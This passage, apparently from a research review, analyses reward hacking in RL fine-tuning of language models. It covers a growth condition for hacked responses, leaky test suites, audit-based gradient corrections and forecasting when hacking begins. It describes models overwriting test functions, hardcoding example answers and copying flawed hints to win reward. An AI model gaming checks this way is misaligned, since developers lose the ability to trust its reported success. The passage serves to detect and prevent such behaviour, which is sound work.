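The hacked share grows if and only if the expression in square brackets is positive. Its first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if a step toward correct responses and away from rejected ones would increase the odds of a hack relative to a correct response. Negative leakage pushes the hacked share down.

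The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. It exists because the hacks a model already produces contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. If the average scores stay the same, a larger share means a larger bias, so growth in the share can lead to more growth. But the scores change during training, and the condition describes only the current moment.

### How length and frequency change what a cosine means

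The following illustration uses a log-linear policy, in which each response has a fixed feature vector φ and a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ holds the parameters. There is one response in each group, and the rejected response has features of zero. The differences between the scores then equal the differences between the features, so the condition becomes

(φ_H − φ_G)·φ_G + q‖φ_H − φ_G‖² > 0.

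Suppose the correct and hacked features both have length 1 and the cosine between them is c. The leakage is c − 1 and the squared distance between the features is 2(1 − c), so the condition simplifies to

(1 − c)(2q − 1) > 0.

If the two vectors differ, the hacked share grows only if q exceeds one half, whatever the cosine. A lower cosine makes the more common behavior's share grow faster.

A high cosine still makes hacking grow faster. Suppose few of the model's responses are accepted, and a tenth of the accepted ones are hacks. The hacked share will shrink, but hacks can become more frequent in absolute terms. At a cosine of zero, the probability of a hack grows a ninth as fast, in proportional terms, as the probability of a correct response. At a cosine of 0.9, it grows 92% as fast.

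If the hacked features instead have length 2, the same small change in the parameters can alter the hack's log-probability by more. With a cosine of 0.4, the inner product is 0.8, the leakage is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the squared distance is 1 + 4 − 1.6 = 3.4. The hacked share grows once q exceeds 0.2/3.4, or about 0.06. The table shows this threshold for other lengths and cosines, with the correct features at length 1.

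| Length of hacked features | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.4 | Cosine 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 94% | never grows |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% | grows at any share |

A higher cosine favors the task in the top row, leaves the threshold unchanged in the middle row, and favors the exploit in the bottom row. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the relative lengths of the two average scores and how often the exploit currently occurs. The fraction of task gain that remains after a projection, 1 − cos², does not account for either.

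Differences in average gradient length may explain how a rare exploit can overtake a more common skill. Rewriting a test function works in much the same way on every problem, while correct solutions differ. If 100 correct solutions have mutually perpendicular gradients of length 1, their average has length 0.1, whereas 100 hacks with identical gradients of length 1 have an average of length 1. Wang, Pham and colleagues found that individual hacks and honest responses had gradients of about equal length, but the growth condition depends on the group averages, which could still differ a lot. This explanation is a conjecture for the LeetCode and leaked-answer runs.

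### The influence of rejected responses

The growth condition also includes s_N, the average score of the rejected responses, which a comparison of task and exploit gradients leaves out. Moya and colleagues tested its effect in a simulation with eight prompts and groups of 16 responses. The policy was log-linear, and the average feature vectors of correct and hacked responses were perpendicular and equal in length. At the start, the acceptance rate was two thirds and the hacked share was 30%, which gave a hack bias of 1.2.

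The next runs differed only in the features of the rejected responses, which set the initial leakage to +1, −1 or −3. With a leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly and then declined. With −1, it rose for longer before declining. With −3, correctness and reward both rose throughout.

The settings of the three cases imply initial cosines of about −0.41, −0.72 and −0.80, respectively, between the gradients of the correct and hacked groups. Despite these negative cosines, the hacked share grew in two of the three cases because the exploit's own contribution to the reward gradient was large enough.

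The exploit's initial frequency also mattered. With a leakage of −1, the condition gives a threshold of 25% for the initial hacked share. When Moya and colleagues varied this share, correctness rose throughout training at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. They found the same pattern when they replaced the log-linear policy with a small neural network.

### Errors that persist without spreading

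Test suites for programming problems often accept wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when a model is rewarded for passing such a suite. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 Python problems that had about three tests each. A program was a false positive if it passed those tests but failed a separate set of about 105 tests.

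False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share was also flat in a Llama model and declined slightly in a DeepSeek model, and it did not grow in 800-step runs with those two models either. About 48% of the false positives from the Qwen model were incorrect programs. In most of the others, the stricter tests or the way they were run caused the failure.

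The behavior of these errors fits the growth condition. They read like honest attempts, so their gradients may resemble those of correct solutions, and the hacked share can't change if the two average score vectors are equal. They also lack a common trick. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang verified were different, so their average score vector could be short. Zhang did not measure these gradients, but found that the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes.

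The share of false positives varied widely between problems. Before training, Zhang sampled programs from the original model to find problems with weak tests. On those problems, 46% of rewarded responses during training were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. The growth condition applies to probabilities averaged over all prompts, so a stable average doesn't mean that every problem is stable.

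Random verifier errors should do less harm than errors that reward the same wrong response every time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO with a verifier that randomly misjudges some responses. In this model, incorrect responses die out as long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, and the noise mainly slows learning.

A hack that passes the verifier every time earns as much reward as a correct response. Rad and colleagues predict that, among responses with equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start will come to dominate. This matches the threshold of one half in the equal-length example. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic verifier errors could delay learning, stop it early or make it collapse. The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of which would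 happen.

### What the training record cannot reveal

To apply the growth condition, researchers must know which accepted responses are hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to identify the hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward, gradient and parameter.

Suppose that responses of types A and B both earn the full reward, but one type is correct and the other is a hack. The verifier gives the same rewards whichever type is the hack, so training with the same random choices produces the same responses, the same gradients and the same final model. Any algorithm that uses only the training record to identify the hack must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

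The same argument applies to controlling the exploit. An update that makes B less likely without making A less likely is ideal if B is the hack and harmful if B is the correct solution. Gradient regularization can't distinguish these cases, because its penalty depends only on the reward and the policy. In the simulation, its strongest setting reduced hacks without reducing correct responses at less than a quarter of the recorded times. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two groups, the same updates never reduced hacks without also reducing correct responses.

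Finding an exploit direction therefore requires outside information about correctness. Wu and Tang used sentence pairs; Deng, Huang and colleagues used clean training data; and Wang, Pham and colleagues used a few labels for their clusters. If clustering has already separated hacks from correct solutions, one accurate label is enough to identify the hacks.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of correctness, but it doesn't imply that monitors will fail in practice. For example, a monitor that recognizes a print statement as a useless test uses programming knowledge that the reward doesn't contain.

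### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues audit selected accepted responses to check whether they are correct, then use the results to estimate the exploit gradient b. The simplest correction, called the raw audit correction, subtracts λb from the reward gradient, where λ sets the correction's strength. This is equivalent to training on the reward minus a penalty of λ for each exploit. If the task and exploit gradients overlap, the correction can also make correct responses less likely.

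Projected audit correction avoids this by first removing the component of b that lies along the reward gradient:

u = −λ[b − (b·g / ‖g‖²) g].

Training then follows g + u. Since the correction u is perpendicular to g, it does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows, to first order. Accepted responses are either correct or hacked, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct responses.

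In the earlier example, a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3), so the reward gradient is (4, 4). The component of b along it is (2, 2), and subtracting this from b leaves (−1, 1). The corrected update is (4 + λ, 4 − λ). It improves the task at a rate of 16 + 2λ and strengthens the exploit at a rate of 16 − 2λ, and these rates always sum to 32. The exploit stops growing at λ = 8 and becomes less likely above 8. At λ = 8 the update is (12, −4), which points in the same direction as the projected task gradient (2.4, −0.8).

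If the task and exploit gradients are parallel, the projection removes all of b, so the method can't separate the behaviors. The correction also weakens when correct responses are very rare, because the reward gradient is then almost the same as b.

The guarantee requires more than a large enough λ. The gradients must be exact, and the audits must cover every hack that the model produces. The part of b perpendicular to g must also stay sufficiently large, with a squared length of at least κpq for some positive constant κ. If D is the largest value that (s_H − s_G)·g reaches, or zero if it is never positive, then

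q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

The effect of the initial hacked share decays over time, but continued pressure from the reward can leave some hacking in place. A stronger correction lowers the level where hacking settles.

Partial audits can still work if the hacks they find have a gradient similar to that of the hacks they miss. When the auditor selects accepted responses at random with a known probability, dividing each detected hack's contribution by that probability gives an estimate that is correct on average. At an audit rate of one quarter, each detected hack counts four times, which makes the estimate noisier.

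### The test on a language model

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer therefore had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained at least one error, so copying it was a hack.

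The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round. The table shows averages over five runs, measured on test prompts.

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | none | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
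| Raw correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Ordinary training nearly eliminated correct answers while the reward approached its maximum. Projected audit correction reversed this outcome. With a quarter of accepted responses audited, the method needed an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

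The audits seem to matter more than the projection. Compared with the raw correction, projection sped up the separation but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it after five rounds, and 98.1% and 90.0% after ten. But the raw correction, without projection, ended with slightly higher correctness at every audit rate. It is close to the fixed penalty that critics of gradient surgery would want as a baseline, although the researchers rescaled both corrections at each step.

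The experiment tests the correction better than it tests the growth condition. More than half of accepted responses were already hacks when GRPO began, and the researchers didn't measure leakage or hack bias in the language model. The model already gave correct answers about 30% of the time, so the correction had a common behavior to reinforce. On hard problems, correct responses may be too rare for the correction to work as well.

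A model may also remain able to return to an exploit after training makes it less likely. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with exploitable tests. When they switched to a reward based on complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the exploitable reward, and hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Developers might therefore have to keep auditing the model while the loophole remains.

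### Forecasting hacking from behavior

The growth condition shows which quantities matter at one moment, but a developer would rather know when hacking will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict this from behavior, without measuring gradients or hidden states. They recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems. In most runs, the model could overwrite the test function, and in the others it could hardcode the answers to example tests. They define the onset of hacking as the first step when at least half the rollouts are hacks.

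For each problem, SimHack keeps an estimate of the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities and updates the probabilities for every problem. It uses real runs to estimate how a rewarded response to one problem changes behavior on the others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

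In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. For comparison, they estimated each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe.

| Forecast based on | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
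|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

SimHack can predict onset more accurately than five real runs because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe, and the simulator can easily produce 100 runs. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the onset threshold and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. SimHack's advantage was much smaller when predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer.

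The model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also treated hacking as a matter of training dynamics, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva credit it with showing that the initial frequency of hacks is informative. In their own runs, however, a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach onset. Using more rollouts per problem or starting with easy problems could make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems left for later produce too few correct solutions to compete with hacks, much like the shortage of honest reward that Wu and Tang described.

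The researchers also used SimHack's forecasts to select four problem orders, then trained real models with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began.

Very rare exploits are harder to forecast because ordinary sampling may never produce one. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* examines whether importance sampling, which draws responses from a different distribution and reweights them, can estimate such small probabilities. This is difficult partly because a model can write the same hack in many ways.

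Internal measurements can add information once training has begun. Beigi and colleagues showed their model a fixed set of hacks at each checkpoint and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. The share of hacks for which the model showed all three kinds of understanding crossed a threshold about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 5% where this share was low and 37% where it was high. Activation directions for the same three kinds of understanding gave a signal four to seven steps earlier. But the researchers computed those directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken over, so they could not have used them as a warning during that run.

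SimHack's eight test recipes all start from the same model and draw on the same problems, so a single cosine between the task and exploit gradients, averaged over those problems before training, would be identical for all eight and couldn't rank them. To forecast new recipes at least as well as SimHack does, a geometric predictor would need to account for the order of the problems and the other training settings. It might do this by measuring the inner products between the hack gradients of different problems, which estimate how much reinforcing a hack on one problem encourages hacking on another. SimHack has to learn those influences from complete training runs.
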